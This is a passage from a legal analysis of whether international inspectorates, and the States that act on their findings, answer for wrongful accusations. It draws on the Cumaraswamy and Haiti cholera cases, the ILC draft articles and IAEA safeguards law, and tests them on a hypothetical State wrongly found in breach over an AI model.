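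The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken as a UN expert and was immune. Malaysia's foreign minister did not pass this on to the courts but filed a certificate that in effect left them to decide whether the immunity applied. The High Court in Kuala Lumpur treated the Secretary-General's note as merely "an opinion" and allowed the first case to continue. In February 1998 Malaysia's highest court refused Cumaraswamy permission to appeal, calling him "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". He then received bills for legal costs of 860,000 ringgit, about $215,000.

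When talks between the UN and Malaysia failed, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ for an opinion. On 29 April 1999 the Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune from every kind of legal process over the interview. It held by the same majority that the Malaysian courts should have settled the question of immunity first. By thirteen votes to two, it found that the government should have told the courts the Secretary-General's view. It held unanimously that Cumaraswamy should not have to bear any costs the courts had imposed on him.

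The Court asked only whether Cumaraswamy had made his remarks in the course of his mission, and declined to judge whether they were apt. An inspector working under similar rules would therefore be immune even if the report turned out to be false. The Court also held that national courts must give "the greatest weight" to the Secretary-General's finding that an agent was acting officially, and may set it aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

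The Court held that national courts may not hear claims against the UN for damage its agents cause, but this immunity did not settle whether compensation was due. Such claims must go through the procedures that Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to set up for private-law disputes and disputes involving officials with immunity.

The lawsuits took two more years to end. A High Court judge struck out the first in July 2000, accepting that the ICJ's opinion bound Malaysian courts, but made each side pay its own costs. *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000), from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization that shares the Court's initials, called the costs decision "partisan rather than judicial". According to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*, another judge indicated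 in March 2001 that he did not consider the opinion binding, before the remaining plaintiffs gave up.

The case strongly supports protection for individual experts. Cumaraswamy, who had done unpaid work for the UN, spent more than four years defending himself in his own country, even though a treaty made him immune. But the plaintiffs, even if their claim was weak, did not get a decision from the ICJ on whether he had defamed them. A wrongly accused State would face the same difficulty, since a ruling on immunity would leave the accusation unresolved.

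### When the claimant has nowhere else to go

Immunity is easiest to defend when the claimant has another way to obtain a decision. Three disputes show how courts and organizations have dealt with the objection that the claimant has no such alternative.

#### Waite and Kennedy

The European Court of Human Rights case *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) concerned two British men who had worked for the European Space Agency in Darmstadt through outside companies. When the work ended, they asked the German courts to recognize them as the agency's employees. The agency invoked its immunity, and the courts dismissed the claims.

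The men complained that Germany had violated their right of access to a court. The European Court found no violation, according to a summary of *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*. It considered immunity a long-standing practice that protects organizations from interference by individual governments, and it found the restriction proportionate. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could go to the agency's appeals board and also seek damages from the companies that had employed them.

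The book chapter *Beer and Regan v Germany* (2016) describes this judgment and a companion case as the first in which an international human rights court addressed the conflict between immunity and access to a court. The judgment is often cited against organizations because it suggests that immunity may be disproportionate if there is no alternative remedy. The European Court limited that idea in 2013, in a case brought by relatives of the Srebrenica victims, when it held that the lack of an alternative remedy did not by itself make the UN's immunity a violation.

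The test is of limited use to an accused State because the right of access to a court belongs to individuals and companies, and a government cannot claim it on its own behalf.

#### Cholera in Haiti

The UN's response to the cholera epidemic in Haiti is the hardest case for defenders of immunity. The disease appeared in October 2010 near a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers, whose sewage had contaminated a river system. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill.

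In 2011 about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. The UN replied in February 2013 that their claims were "not receivable" under Section 29, because considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. It offered no independent body to decide whether this reading of Section 29 was correct. Victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide the settlement procedure the Convention required. A federal court dismissed the case in 2015, and the appeals court agreed in 2016, holding that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had met its obligations under Section 29.

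The political response did not come until December 2016, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized, saying that the UN had not done enough about the outbreak, and announced a plan to raise $400 million for treatment, sanitation and support for victims. The UN did not accept legal liability. Governments could choose whether to contribute, and they gave only a small part of the money.

An inspectorate could use the UN's argument even more easily, since deciding that a State has broken an arms agreement is plainly a political and policy matter. The Haiti cholera case also casts doubt on political correction as a substitute for a court. The victims waited six years for an apology, although the scientific evidence against the UN was strong long before then. An accused government might do better, because States have more influence in international organizations than cholera victims do, but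 the outcome would still depend largely on its allies.

#### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, saying the plant had polluted their land and water.

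The case depended on the meaning of a 1945 US law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. The IFC argued that this meant the almost complete immunity that governments had in 1945. It warned that allowing more lawsuits would hamper development lending and bring foreign disputes into American courts. In February 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to one. The majority held that organizations have whatever immunity foreign governments have today, and US law now allows lawsuits against governments over their commercial activities.

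The Court answered the IFC's warning by noting that an organization's founding treaty can give it more protection, and that some lending might not count as commercial. The plaintiffs still lost when lower courts dismissed their case again, in 2020 and 2021, because it mainly concerned events in India.

*Jam* makes little difference to inspectorates. The UN's immunity comes from a treaty, which the ruling did not affect. An inspectorate protected in the United States only by the 1945 law could still argue that an official finding on a State's compliance is not a commercial activity. The case shows that the extent of immunity can vary by country, depending on which treaties and statutes apply.

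### The ICJ's 2025 opinion

The ICJ returned to the subject on 22 October 2025, in an opinion (United Nations, 2025) on Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organizations in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court describes the UN's immunity from legal process as "broad" and holds that it continues during armed conflict. The Court also repeats the 1999 ruling that States must give the greatest weight to the Secretary-General's view of whether an official acted in an official capacity.

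The International Court of Justice (2025) found by ten votes to one that Israel must fully respect the immunities of UN officials and experts in the territory. Israel rejected the opinion as an attempt to impose political measures on it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

The Court's answer to allegations of bias is the part most relevant to inspectors. Two participants had argued that security concerns and doubts about the neutrality of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, could justify limits on immunity. The Court replied that the UN must prevent and deal with abuses, and that officials may not use immunity as a "shield" for activities outside their functions or against the organization's purposes. A member that suspects abuse must still use the agreed procedures and cannot ignore its obligations based on its own assessment.

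If the same principle applies to an inspectorate, a government cannot arrest an inspector merely because it has decided that a report was biased. An inspector who made an honest error would still have been acting within their functions. Fabricating evidence might fall outside those functions, but the organization would normally be the first to decide whether it did.

The opinion also gives some support to the case for responsibility. The Court explains staff immunity partly by the principle that what officials do in their official capacity counts as an act of the organization. On this view, immunity protects the individual, but the organization remains answerable, though not in a national court.

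### Access to justice in the Commission's 2026 guidelines

The International Law Commission has tried to reconcile the two concerns in its draft guidelines on disputes involving international organizations. It adopted all twelve on first reading on 29 May 2026, as the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports. Guidelines 7 to 12 cover disputes with private parties, meaning people and entities other than States and international organizations. Guideline 8 encourages both sides to settle disputes with due regard for any disparity between them.

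Guideline 9 is addressed to States and provides that immunity "is to be respected". Fife (2026) explained this wording in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* as chair of the drafting committee. Several members wanted "shall", because respect for immunity is more than a recommendation. Others preferred "should", because guidelines only recommend. The agreed phrase is stronger than "should". The committee also removed the word "jurisdictional" so that the guideline would cover the enforcement of judgments as well as lawsuits.

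Under Guideline 10, international organizations should endeavour to settle disputes with private parties and "shall make provision" for suitable ways of doing so, with access to justice. This is wider than the general duty in Section 29 of the 1946 Convention, which covers contracts and other disputes of a private-law character. On its face, the guideline would make it harder to reject a claim like the Haitian one as political. However, Fife described it as an obligation of conduct, so an organization does not have to guarantee that every dispute is settled.

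Guideline 11 adds that organizations should make courts or "reasonable alternative means" more widely accessible. The alternatives could include arbitration, an administrative tribunal or, according to Fife, an ombudsperson. The method must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice. The committee took both the phrase and this minimum standard from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, a staff dispute before the UN Human Rights Committee. It regarded the phrase as an established legal term, which the European Court had also used in *Waite and Kennedy*. It did not intend to oblige organizations to waive immunity or to accept claims in national courts. If a tribunal or similar body makes a binding decision, guideline 12 requires the procedure to respect the rule of law and human rights.

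The International Law Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can still change them on second reading. The Sixth Committee opened its debate on the Commission's report on 26 October 2026.

Guidelines 9 to 12 cover only private parties, so a wrongly accused State cannot rely on them for its own claim. Guidelines 3 to 6 cover disputes between States and organizations. In the invented case, a company in State A that lost its supply of computer chips might be able to invoke guidelines 10 and 11 against the inspectorate, although its government could not. The company would still need a legal basis for compensation, because the guidelines deal with how to settle a dispute and do not make an organization liable for a wrong finding.

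## The case that the States involved should answer

Governments halt shipments and freeze bank accounts, which an inspectorate cannot do. They also request inspections, supply intelligence and vote on findings. An accused State may therefore prefer to claim against the governments that harmed it, because they chose to act and usually have far more money than the organization.

Part Five of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* sets out when a State is responsible in connection with an organization's conduct. The International Law Commission explains that the 2001 articles on State responsibility deliberately left this subject out, but those articles still govern what a State does on its own account. State A might need to rely on Part Five against a government that helped the inspectorate break the law, and on the 2001 articles against a government that stopped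 its chip shipments.

### Membership and voting

In the best-known attempt to make members pay for an organization's failure, banks and metal brokers sued the members of the International Tin Council in the English courts. The Council, an organization of governments that traded tin to steady its price, had run out of money in 1985.

The creditors lost. In the Court of Appeal in 1988, Lord Kerr found no rule of international law that made the members liable in a national court for contracts the Council had concluded in its own name. In the House of Lords in 1989, Lord Templeman found no "plausible evidence" of a rule that members are jointly liable for an organization's debts unless its founding treaty clearly says otherwise.

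These judgments are not conclusive for an accused State, because they concerned private contracts and, as the International Law Commission notes, the judges dealt with international law only incidentally. But the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and practitioners, took the same view in a 1995 resolution, and Germany has defended it in cases over the acts of the European Community, NATO and the UN. Part Five implies the same rule, since its list of situations in which a State is responsible does not include membership alone. Writers still disagree about this rule.

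There are good reasons for the rule. If members automatically shared an organization's responsibility, its separate legal personality would mean much less, and governments would want to supervise every inspection that might cost them money. But a State under inspection has much less choice about which organization it deals with than the banks had, since they could have refused to lend to the Tin Council or demanded guarantees from its members. This difference is a reason to give accused States better protection by treaty, but it does not show that the law already provides it.

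Voting for a finding does not normally make a member State responsible for it. Under Articles 58 and 59, an act that a member carries out in accordance with the organization's rules does not "as such" make it responsible for assisting or directing the organization. The words "as such" allow a different claim, because a State must still respect its own obligations when it acts inside an organization. In 2011 the ICJ held that Greece had broken a 1995 agreement with what is now North Macedonia by objecting to that country's admission to NATO. The Court ruled on Greece's own conduct, not on NATO's decision. Similarly, if a government had promised State A to hold bilateral talks before supporting any accusation, its vote could breach that promise.

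#### Members that accept responsibility

Article 62 makes a member responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or has led that party to rely on its responsibility. Acceptance can be express or implied and can come before or after the wrongful act. But a promise to the organization is not enough. IAEA members agree among themselves to pay for safeguards, which probably gives an accused State no claim against them.

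The International Law Commission cites a 1991 arbitration between the manufacturer Westland Helicopters and the Arab Organization for Industrialization as an example of reliance. The arbitrators found that the "constant support" of the member States had encouraged outsiders to trust the organization to meet its commitments. A small membership may make such trust more reasonable, although the Commission treats it as only one factor. State A would struggle to use this argument because it accepted inspections under an agreement, rather than extending credit based on the members' wealth.

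Even a member that falls under Article 62 presumably has only subsidiary responsibility, so the injured State can turn to that member only if the organization fails to make full reparation.

### Assisting, directing and coercing an inspectorate

Suppose a government gives inspectors a satellite image it knows is false, and the inspectorate accuses an innocent State because of it. Article 58 covers States that aid or assist an organization in a wrongful act. The government knew the circumstances, as the article requires, but the accused State would face two other obstacles.

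A claim under Article 58 requires that the organization itself committed a wrongful act. If the inspectors checked the image carefully and the forgery still deceived them, the organization may not have breached any obligation, so a better forgery may weaken the claim.

The act must also be one that would have been wrongful if the assisting State had committed it. Iran's safeguards agreement binds Iran and the IAEA, not the other governments on the Board. If one of those governments helped the Agency to breach the agreement, Iran would probably have to identify a similar obligation that the government owed to Iran. An accused State may therefore do better to argue that the supplier of the image broke a treaty binding on the supplier, for instance by failing to perform it in good faith.

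Article 59 applies the same conditions to a State that directs and controls an organization in committing a wrongful act. The International Law Commission distinguishes this from taking part in decisions under the organization's rules. A government that dictated a conclusion to an inspector could not plausibly claim to have followed the rules of the IAEA or the OPCW, which forbid such instructions. Other cases are less clear. In its commentary on assistance, the Commission suggests that the size of the membership and the nature of the State's involvement will probably be decisive, and it expects similar problems with direction and control. One State among 35 on the IAEA Board can lobby hard without controlling the result, but a State that dominates an organization of three members might control the result.

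Under Article 60, a State that coerces an organization into an act is responsible if the act would be wrongful for the organization without the coercion and the State knows the circumstances. This applies even if the State did not owe the same obligation itself. Members that follow the organization's rules are not exempt, because the Commission thought it highly unlikely that those rules would permit coercion. But the commentary on the equivalent 2001 rule for States limits coercion to pressure that leaves the victim no effective choice. A threat to withhold one member's contribution would probably not qualify if the inspectorate could continue without the money.

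The organization can remain responsible alongside a State in all these situations. Under Article 48, the injured State can claim against each party responsible for the same wrongful act but cannot recover more than its loss.

#### Using an organization to escape an obligation

Article 61 prevents a State from doing through an organization what it has promised not to do itself. For the article to apply, the organization must have competence over the subject of the State's obligation, and the State must cause it to commit an act that would have breached the obligation if the State had committed it. The act need not be wrongful for the organization. This avoids one of the difficulties with Article 58, since a State could have used a blameless inspectorate to evade its obligation.

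For example, a government might have promised State A never to publish details of State A's AI models. If the government then induced the inspectorate to publish them, State A could rely on Article 61 even if the inspectorate had made no such promise. But the word "circumvention" implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so the article does not cover a government that caused the publication by accident. A single vote would also rarely cause a governing body's decision.

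The International Law Commission drew support for the article from the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that States cannot escape their human rights obligations by transferring powers to an organization. The Court stated or applied this principle in *Waite and Kennedy* and in later cases about a European Community regulation and staff disputes at NATO, but it found no violation in any of them, so the cases support the principle better than they support any particular claim. They also concern the rights of individuals and companies, not those of an accused government.

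### Countermeasures based on a mistaken belief

Governments that punish an innocent State are easier to hold responsible than governments that only voted against it, because the punishment is their own conduct. The claimant must still show that the punishment broke an obligation. A government that has never promised to sell computer chips to State A may normally stop selling them, even if it does so because of a false report. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

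If a trade treaty requires the sales to continue, the government needs a justification. It might invoke a security exception in the treaty or argue that the stoppage was a countermeasure.

Article 49 of the 2001 articles allows an injured State to take countermeasures only against a State that is responsible for an internationally wrongful act. A reasonable suspicion is not enough. According to the commentary on Article 49, a State that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may incur responsibility if the assessment proves incorrect. The retest showed that State A had complied, so there was no wrongful act to respond to. The three States that stopped shipments to State A would therefore be unable to defend the stoppage as a countermeasure for any part of the 90 days.

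Relying on an inspectorate in good faith does not by itself change this result. *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited*, a legal commentary, argues that the IAEA Board may find non-compliance but cannot authoritatively decide that Iran has breached its safeguards agreement, because the Agency is itself a party to it. The commentary argues that only a court or tribunal with jurisdiction could do so. It also expresses doubt that the European Union's 2012 sanctions, which included an oil and gas embargo and a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank, met the conditions for countermeasures.

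The commentary also argues that non-compliance essentially means diverting nuclear material to weapons. That definition is hard to reconcile with the Board's practice of finding non-compliance on other grounds, but the commentary's point about countermeasures does not depend on it. A finding can be good evidence of a breach without being a binding decision that one occurred, and governments that act on it take the risk that it is wrong.

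States outside the agreement would have a further difficulty. Article 54 of the 2001 articles leaves open whether a State that is not itself injured may take countermeasures, because the International Law Commission found practice on this "sparse".

Critics can object that this rule defeats much of the purpose of an inspectorate. States pool their inspections so that each government need not investigate for itself, and a small State may be unable to repeat a technical test. If it is liable for the inspectorate's mistakes, it may wait to act while a real violation continues. Supporters of the rule can reply that a government can often ask for a second test before breaking a treaty. The 2001 articles already require a State to call on the other side to comply and to offer negotiations before it takes countermeasures, although it may take urgent measures to protect its rights. The supporters'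 argument is strongest when the danger is not immediate and the evidence is easy to check.

### When the Security Council orders sanctions

Governments have much better protection if the Security Council has ordered them to act. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations in other treaties. If the Council required all UN members to stop chip exports to State A, State A could not normally hold them responsible for breaking a trade treaty by obeying, even if the Council had relied on a false finding.

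The protection covers only what the Council requires. The European Union adopted what it called "autonomous sanctions" against Iran, which went beyond those the Council had imposed and therefore needed a separate legal basis.

A State's conduct may also remain its own when it is obeying an order. In *Bosphorus* (2005), Ireland had seized an aircraft leased by a Turkish company, acting under a European Community regulation that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The European Court of Human Rights held that the seizure fell within Ireland's jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights, but found no violation because the Community protected human rights to an equivalent standard. A World Trade Organization panel took a different approach the same year, accepting that national authorities act as organs of the Community when they carry out its laws. A company harmed by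 mandatory sanctions may therefore still have a human rights claim against the State that enforced them, even where its government has no claim under a trade treaty.

State A might then try to hold the UN responsible. Under Article 17 of the 2011 Articles, an organization is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by binding its members to do something that would be wrongful if the organization did it. But the UN is unlikely to be a party to the trade treaty, and an honest decision based on a wrong report is not an attempt to evade an obligation. A Council decision could therefore remove State A's claim against the States without giving it one against the UN.

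### Treaty penalties for abusive requests

Two arms control treaties deal directly with States that misuse inspections to harass others. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. The requesting State must provide all appropriate information behind its concern and "refrain from unfounded inspection requests".

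The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The decision requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the Council later reviews whether the accuser abused its right. If it did, the Council "shall examine" whether the accuser should bear any of the financial implications of the inspection, but it does not have to impose a charge.

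The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) sets a stricter test for starting an inspection. Under Article IV, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve a request, and the Council must decide within 96 hours. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to take measures against the requesting State. It can charge that State for the secretariat's preparations, suspend its right to request inspections for a time, or suspend its right to serve on the Council.

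| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible charge to the accuser | Some or all of the financial implications of the inspection | Cost of the secretariat's preparations |
| Other penalties named for abuse | None | Temporary loss of the right to request inspections or serve on the Council |

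Both treaties forbid unfounded requests, but neither provides for a charge when a request is merely unfounded. An accusing State that made an honest mistake might have broken the treaty without facing these penalties. Neither article expressly provides compensation for the accused State's lost trade, but that State could still argue that the breach entitles it to reparation under general law, unless the treaty's own procedure replaces the general rules.

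No State has faced either penalty. No member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because 44 listed States must all ratify it, and the United States and China, both on the list, have not. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) records drills of the treaty's inspection system.

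States have instead used procedures with no specific penalty for abuse. They have asked the OPCW for special missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom jointly requested clarification under paragraph 4 of Article IX, and Russia responded eight days later, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Such a request can lead to an expert report or a special session of the Council, but the rules on abuse apply only to challenge inspections.

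Governments can also act without using the treaty's procedures. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection instead. A penalty that applies only to formal requests does not restrain a government that acts without making one, and a heavy penalty might encourage governments to skip the request.

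### When every State acted in good faith

These rules work best against a State that lied, applied improper pressure or broke a treaty. In State A's case, nobody forged evidence, the governing body followed its rules, and the three States believed the finding. The inspectorate's own grading was faulty. Articles 58 to 62 would probably make none of the States responsible. (A State that had supplied the faulty AI tool would raise separate questions.)

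State A's claim would then depend mainly on its trade treaties. If those treaties required the three States to keep selling chips and contained no applicable exception, the three States might owe compensation for the $400 million loss, even though they neither designed nor ran the test. Without such treaties, they would probably owe nothing. This is a strong objection to relying on State responsibility alone, because compensation would depend little on who made the mistake or could have prevented it.

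Supporters could answer that the members should fund compensation for the inspectorate's errors because they created it. Article 40 of the 2011 Articles partly supports this, since members must take any measures the organization's rules require to enable it to make reparation. But this duty arises only if the organization itself owes reparation, so State A would first have to prove that the inspectorate had committed a wrongful act.

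## When a wrong finding breaches international law

State A can prove that the finding against it was false, but under Article 4 of the 2011 Articles it must also show that the inspectorate broke an international obligation. Iran's safeguards agreement, the obvious model, does not oblige the Agency to reach a correct finding. Supporters of responsibility therefore look for a duty that the inspectorate broke while reaching its finding. Defenders of immunity can reply that inspectors who followed the agreed procedures did not break any duty.

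### What counts as a breach under Article 10

Under Article 10, an organization commits a breach when its act "is not in conformity with what is required of it" by an international obligation. Under Article 11, that obligation must already bind the organization when it acts. If States respond to the State A affair by adding a duty of accuracy to the agreement, State A will not be able to use that duty to show that the earlier finding was a breach.

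The duties in Iran's safeguards agreement plainly count as international obligations, because the agreement is a treaty.

An organization's own rules are harder to classify. They include its founding treaty, decisions, resolutions and established practice. Article 10 covers any international obligation that these rules create towards members, but it does not settle which rules create one. The commentary, published in the International Law Commission's 2011 yearbook, records several views. Many lawyers regard all the rules of a treaty-based organization as international law. Others think an organization's internal law, once created, forms a legal system separate from international law. Some treat highly integrated organizations, such as the European Union, as a special case, and some would exclude certain administrative regulations from international law because of their source and subject.

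The Commission did not choose between these views. The ICJ had dealt with a similar problem in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, where a UN representative had issued a constitutional framework for the territory. The Court held that the framework had an international legal character because its binding force came from a Security Council resolution, even though it regulated matters usually left to domestic law.

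That reasoning suggests that a rule with a clear basis in the founding treaty is more likely to create an international obligation than one a manager wrote. Suppose an inspectorate's founding treaty requires the governing body to hear the accused State, and its laboratory manual requires a second test. If the governing body refuses the hearing, it probably breaches an international obligation. A technician who skips the second test violates the manual, but the organization may not have breached any international obligation. State A could still cite the manual as evidence of what careful inspectors do, provided the treaty itself contains a duty of care.

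An organization can also break its own rules in the accused State's favour. In *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, Ford (2012), a former US envoy on nuclear non-proliferation, argues that the Agency violated its Statute for about two years by not reporting Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. He considers this the only time in the affair that the Agency exceeded its legal powers. The charge is doubtful because the Statute sets no deadline for reporting. Even if Ford is right, any complaint would be for other members to make, because the delay protected Iran.

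Under Article 12, a breach that consists of a single act occurs when the organization performs the act, even if its effects continue. If the vote against State A was wrongful, the breach probably occurred only on the day of the vote, although the trade losses lasted 90 days. A refusal to withdraw the finding after the retest could be a further, continuing breach, but only if the inspectorate had an obligation to correct its errors.

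### What the IAEA owes Iran

Iran's agreement gives the Agency both duties of result and duties of care. The Agency breaches a duty of result whenever it fails to produce what the agreement requires, but it breaches a duty of care only if its efforts or procedure fall short. The five articles most relevant to a false accusation contain both kinds of duty.

| Article | What the Agency must do | Type of duty |
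|---|---|---|
| 4 | Design its safeguards work to avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear activities | Care |
| 5 | Take every precaution to protect secrets | Care |
| 5 | Keep safeguards information within the permitted circle | Result |
| 7 | Make independent measurements and observations | Result |
| 7 | Take due account of how effective Iran's own accounting system is | Care |
| 19 | Take account of the degree of assurance that safeguards have provided | Care |
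| 19 | Give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board | Care |
| 30 | State how much material is unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy | Result |

Article 7 would matter most if inspectors had relied on somebody else's work. If they copied figures from a foreign intelligence file and measured nothing themselves, the Agency would be in breach even if the figures were correct. The same would not follow from a faulty instrument, because the article requires inspectors to make independent measurements but does not guarantee their accuracy. Iran would have a better argument if the method could never have worked, because the Agency must apply safeguards "in such a manner as to enable it to verify" Iran's accounts.

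Article 30 concerns nuclear material accounting. Suppose a plant's records list 1,000 kilograms of uranium and inspectors find 994, leaving 6 kilograms unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate only to within 8 kilograms either way, the uranium may not be missing at all. An Agency statement that correctly reported the 6 kilograms but omitted the margin of error would breach Article 30.

It is less clear whether the Agency breaches Article 30 if it states a margin of 2 kilograms when the true margin is 8. The article requires the Agency to give limits of accuracy, and a tribunal would have to decide whether carelessly calculated limits satisfy it. Article 30 covers only the technical conclusion for each material balance area, a part of the nuclear system for which the Agency tracks the material that enters and leaves. A Board resolution that omitted the margin would therefore probably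 not breach it, but the Board would have difficulty showing that it had considered the degree of assurance, as Article 19 requires.

Article 4, which a State that has lost trade might invoke first, requires the Agency only to implement safeguards "in a manner designed" to avoid hampering economic development or the "international exchange of nuclear material". The Agency has not obviously breached that duty if a sensibly designed inspection ends in a false report and foreign suppliers cancel their contracts. Articles 8 and 9 limit the information inspectors may demand and the inconvenience they may cause, so they too protect Iran better against intrusive inspections than against false conclusions.

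Article 19 is more useful to a wrongly accused State because it regulates how the Board reaches a decision. If the Board received a report in the morning and voted that afternoon to refer the case to the Security Council without letting Iran answer, it would be hard to argue that Iran had had "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Iran could show a breach without proving that its answer would have changed the vote, although it might need to prove this to obtain compensation.

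However, the Board owes these duties "in taking such action", which appears to mean the reports and other measures that follow a finding. The Agency could therefore argue that the Board may adopt a finding first and hear Iran later, before it reports to the Security Council. Iran could reply that trading partners react to the finding itself, so a later hearing comes too late. Iran could also rely on Article 21, which entitles it to bring any question about the agreement to the Board and to take part in the discussion.

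A deliberately false finding is the easiest to classify as a breach. Treaty parties must perform their obligations in good faith, and an inspector who invented a measurement would put the Agency in breach of that principle as well as of Article 7. Most errors are not deliberate. If a sample is contaminated or a photograph is misread, the Agency breaches the agreement only if it failed to do something the agreement required.

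### "Not able to verify"

Under Article 19, the Board can act once it concludes that the Agency is "not able to verify" that all nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Because this conclusion concerns what the Agency can establish, it may be correct even when the State is innocent.

A State that has never diverted any uranium could lose its accounting records in a fire. If inspectors could not reconstruct several years of deliveries, the Board might find under Article 19 that the Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion. Copies of the records found two years later might show that nothing was missing, but the finding would still have been true on the day of the vote, because the Agency did not then have the records it needed to rule out diversion.

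Ford calls the resulting standard of proof for a report to the Security Council "actually fairly low", since the Board need only conclude that it is not sure enough. He accepts that the Board could therefore report States against which there is no evidence. In his view, a basic safeguards agreement gives inspectors such limited tools that the Board might be "all but compel[led]" to report a State because they cannot check further. He therefore argues that the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, protects the States that accept it. This argument is reasonable, but it also implies that a State could keep every promise in its basic agreement and still be reported.

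The Board used the formula against Iran in its resolution of 12 June 2025, as JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) records. PIR Center's *The JCPOA and the Integrity of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2025) objects that no IAEA report since 2003 had found signs that Iran diverted safeguarded material from peaceful activities. The Board did not need evidence of diversion to use the formula, so this objection does not contradict the formula even if it is correct.

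To show that an Article 19 finding was false, a State must prove that the Agency was able to verify non-diversion. It might do so by showing that the inspectors already held complete data and misread them. But the evidence would probably be in the Agency's inviolable archives, and the agreement excludes such findings from arbitration.

A State might instead accept that the finding was true and argue that the Agency was itself to blame for being unable to verify. If inspectors lost the samples or never asked for the relevant records, Iran could claim that the Agency had failed to apply safeguards as Article 7 requires. The Agency would no doubt reply that Iran had restricted access. A tribunal would have to decide which side's conduct had prevented verification, and a State that had kept inspectors out would be unlikely to succeed.

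A finding of non-compliance can be easier to refute than a finding that compliance could not be verified. If the Board finds that a State failed to declare a shipment of uranium, and the State produces the declaration with the Agency's stamp on it, the finding was wrong. The finding against State A, that a model had crossed the threshold, was of this kind. If the governing body had found only that it was "not able to verify" compliance, the retest would have helped State A less. State A would have had to argue that only the inspectorate's grading mistake had prevented it from verifying compliance from the start.

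### The dispute over authority and proof

Lawyers have argued for years about the legal force of an IAEA finding and how much evidence it needs. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, objects that the Agency is one of the two parties to a safeguards agreement and so cannot rule authoritatively that the other has broken it. In *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (a CSA is a comprehensive safeguards agreement), a book extract published by Arms Control Law, he sees "no precedent or analogue in international law" for such a ruling.

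Joyner adds that the IAEA Statute gives the Agency technical tasks and refers disputes about the Statute's meaning to the ICJ. This is weaker evidence than his point about the two parties, since a dispute over a safeguards agreement need not involve the meaning of the Statute. He also contrasts non-compliance, which can consist of accounting lapses, with a "material breach" under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. He therefore regards a finding of non-compliance as a "preliminary technical determination". He would treat the Agency's decision as alleging a material breach only if the Agency suspended the State's membership, and even then not as establishing one.

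*Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* quotes Joyner with approval and adds a demanding standard of proof. In cases such as *Corfu Channel* and *Genocide*, the ICJ had to be fully convinced before it would uphold exceptionally grave charges against a State. The commentary would apply this "beyond reasonable doubt" standard to any allegation that a State had diverted nuclear material to weapons, even outside a court. It argues that the IAEA's November 2011 report on Iran did not meet this standard, because the Agency had assessed only the "overall credibility" of documents about weapons-related work. The same author complains, in an extract from a related article quoted beneath Arms Control Law's *Compliance with nonproliferation treaties* (2013), that governments word their accusations so generally that the burden of proof shifts to Iran.

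Ford defends the Agency mainly on the facts. Iran at first refused inspectors access to a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, saying it had no undeclared nuclear material. It delayed the visit while it renovated the building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium it had imported in 1991 and not declared. Ford concludes that the finding of non-compliance was "amply justified and painstakingly documented". Because Iran admitted the main facts, the finding that it had failed to declare material would probably meet even the stricter standard, although this does not prove that Iran diverted material to weapons.

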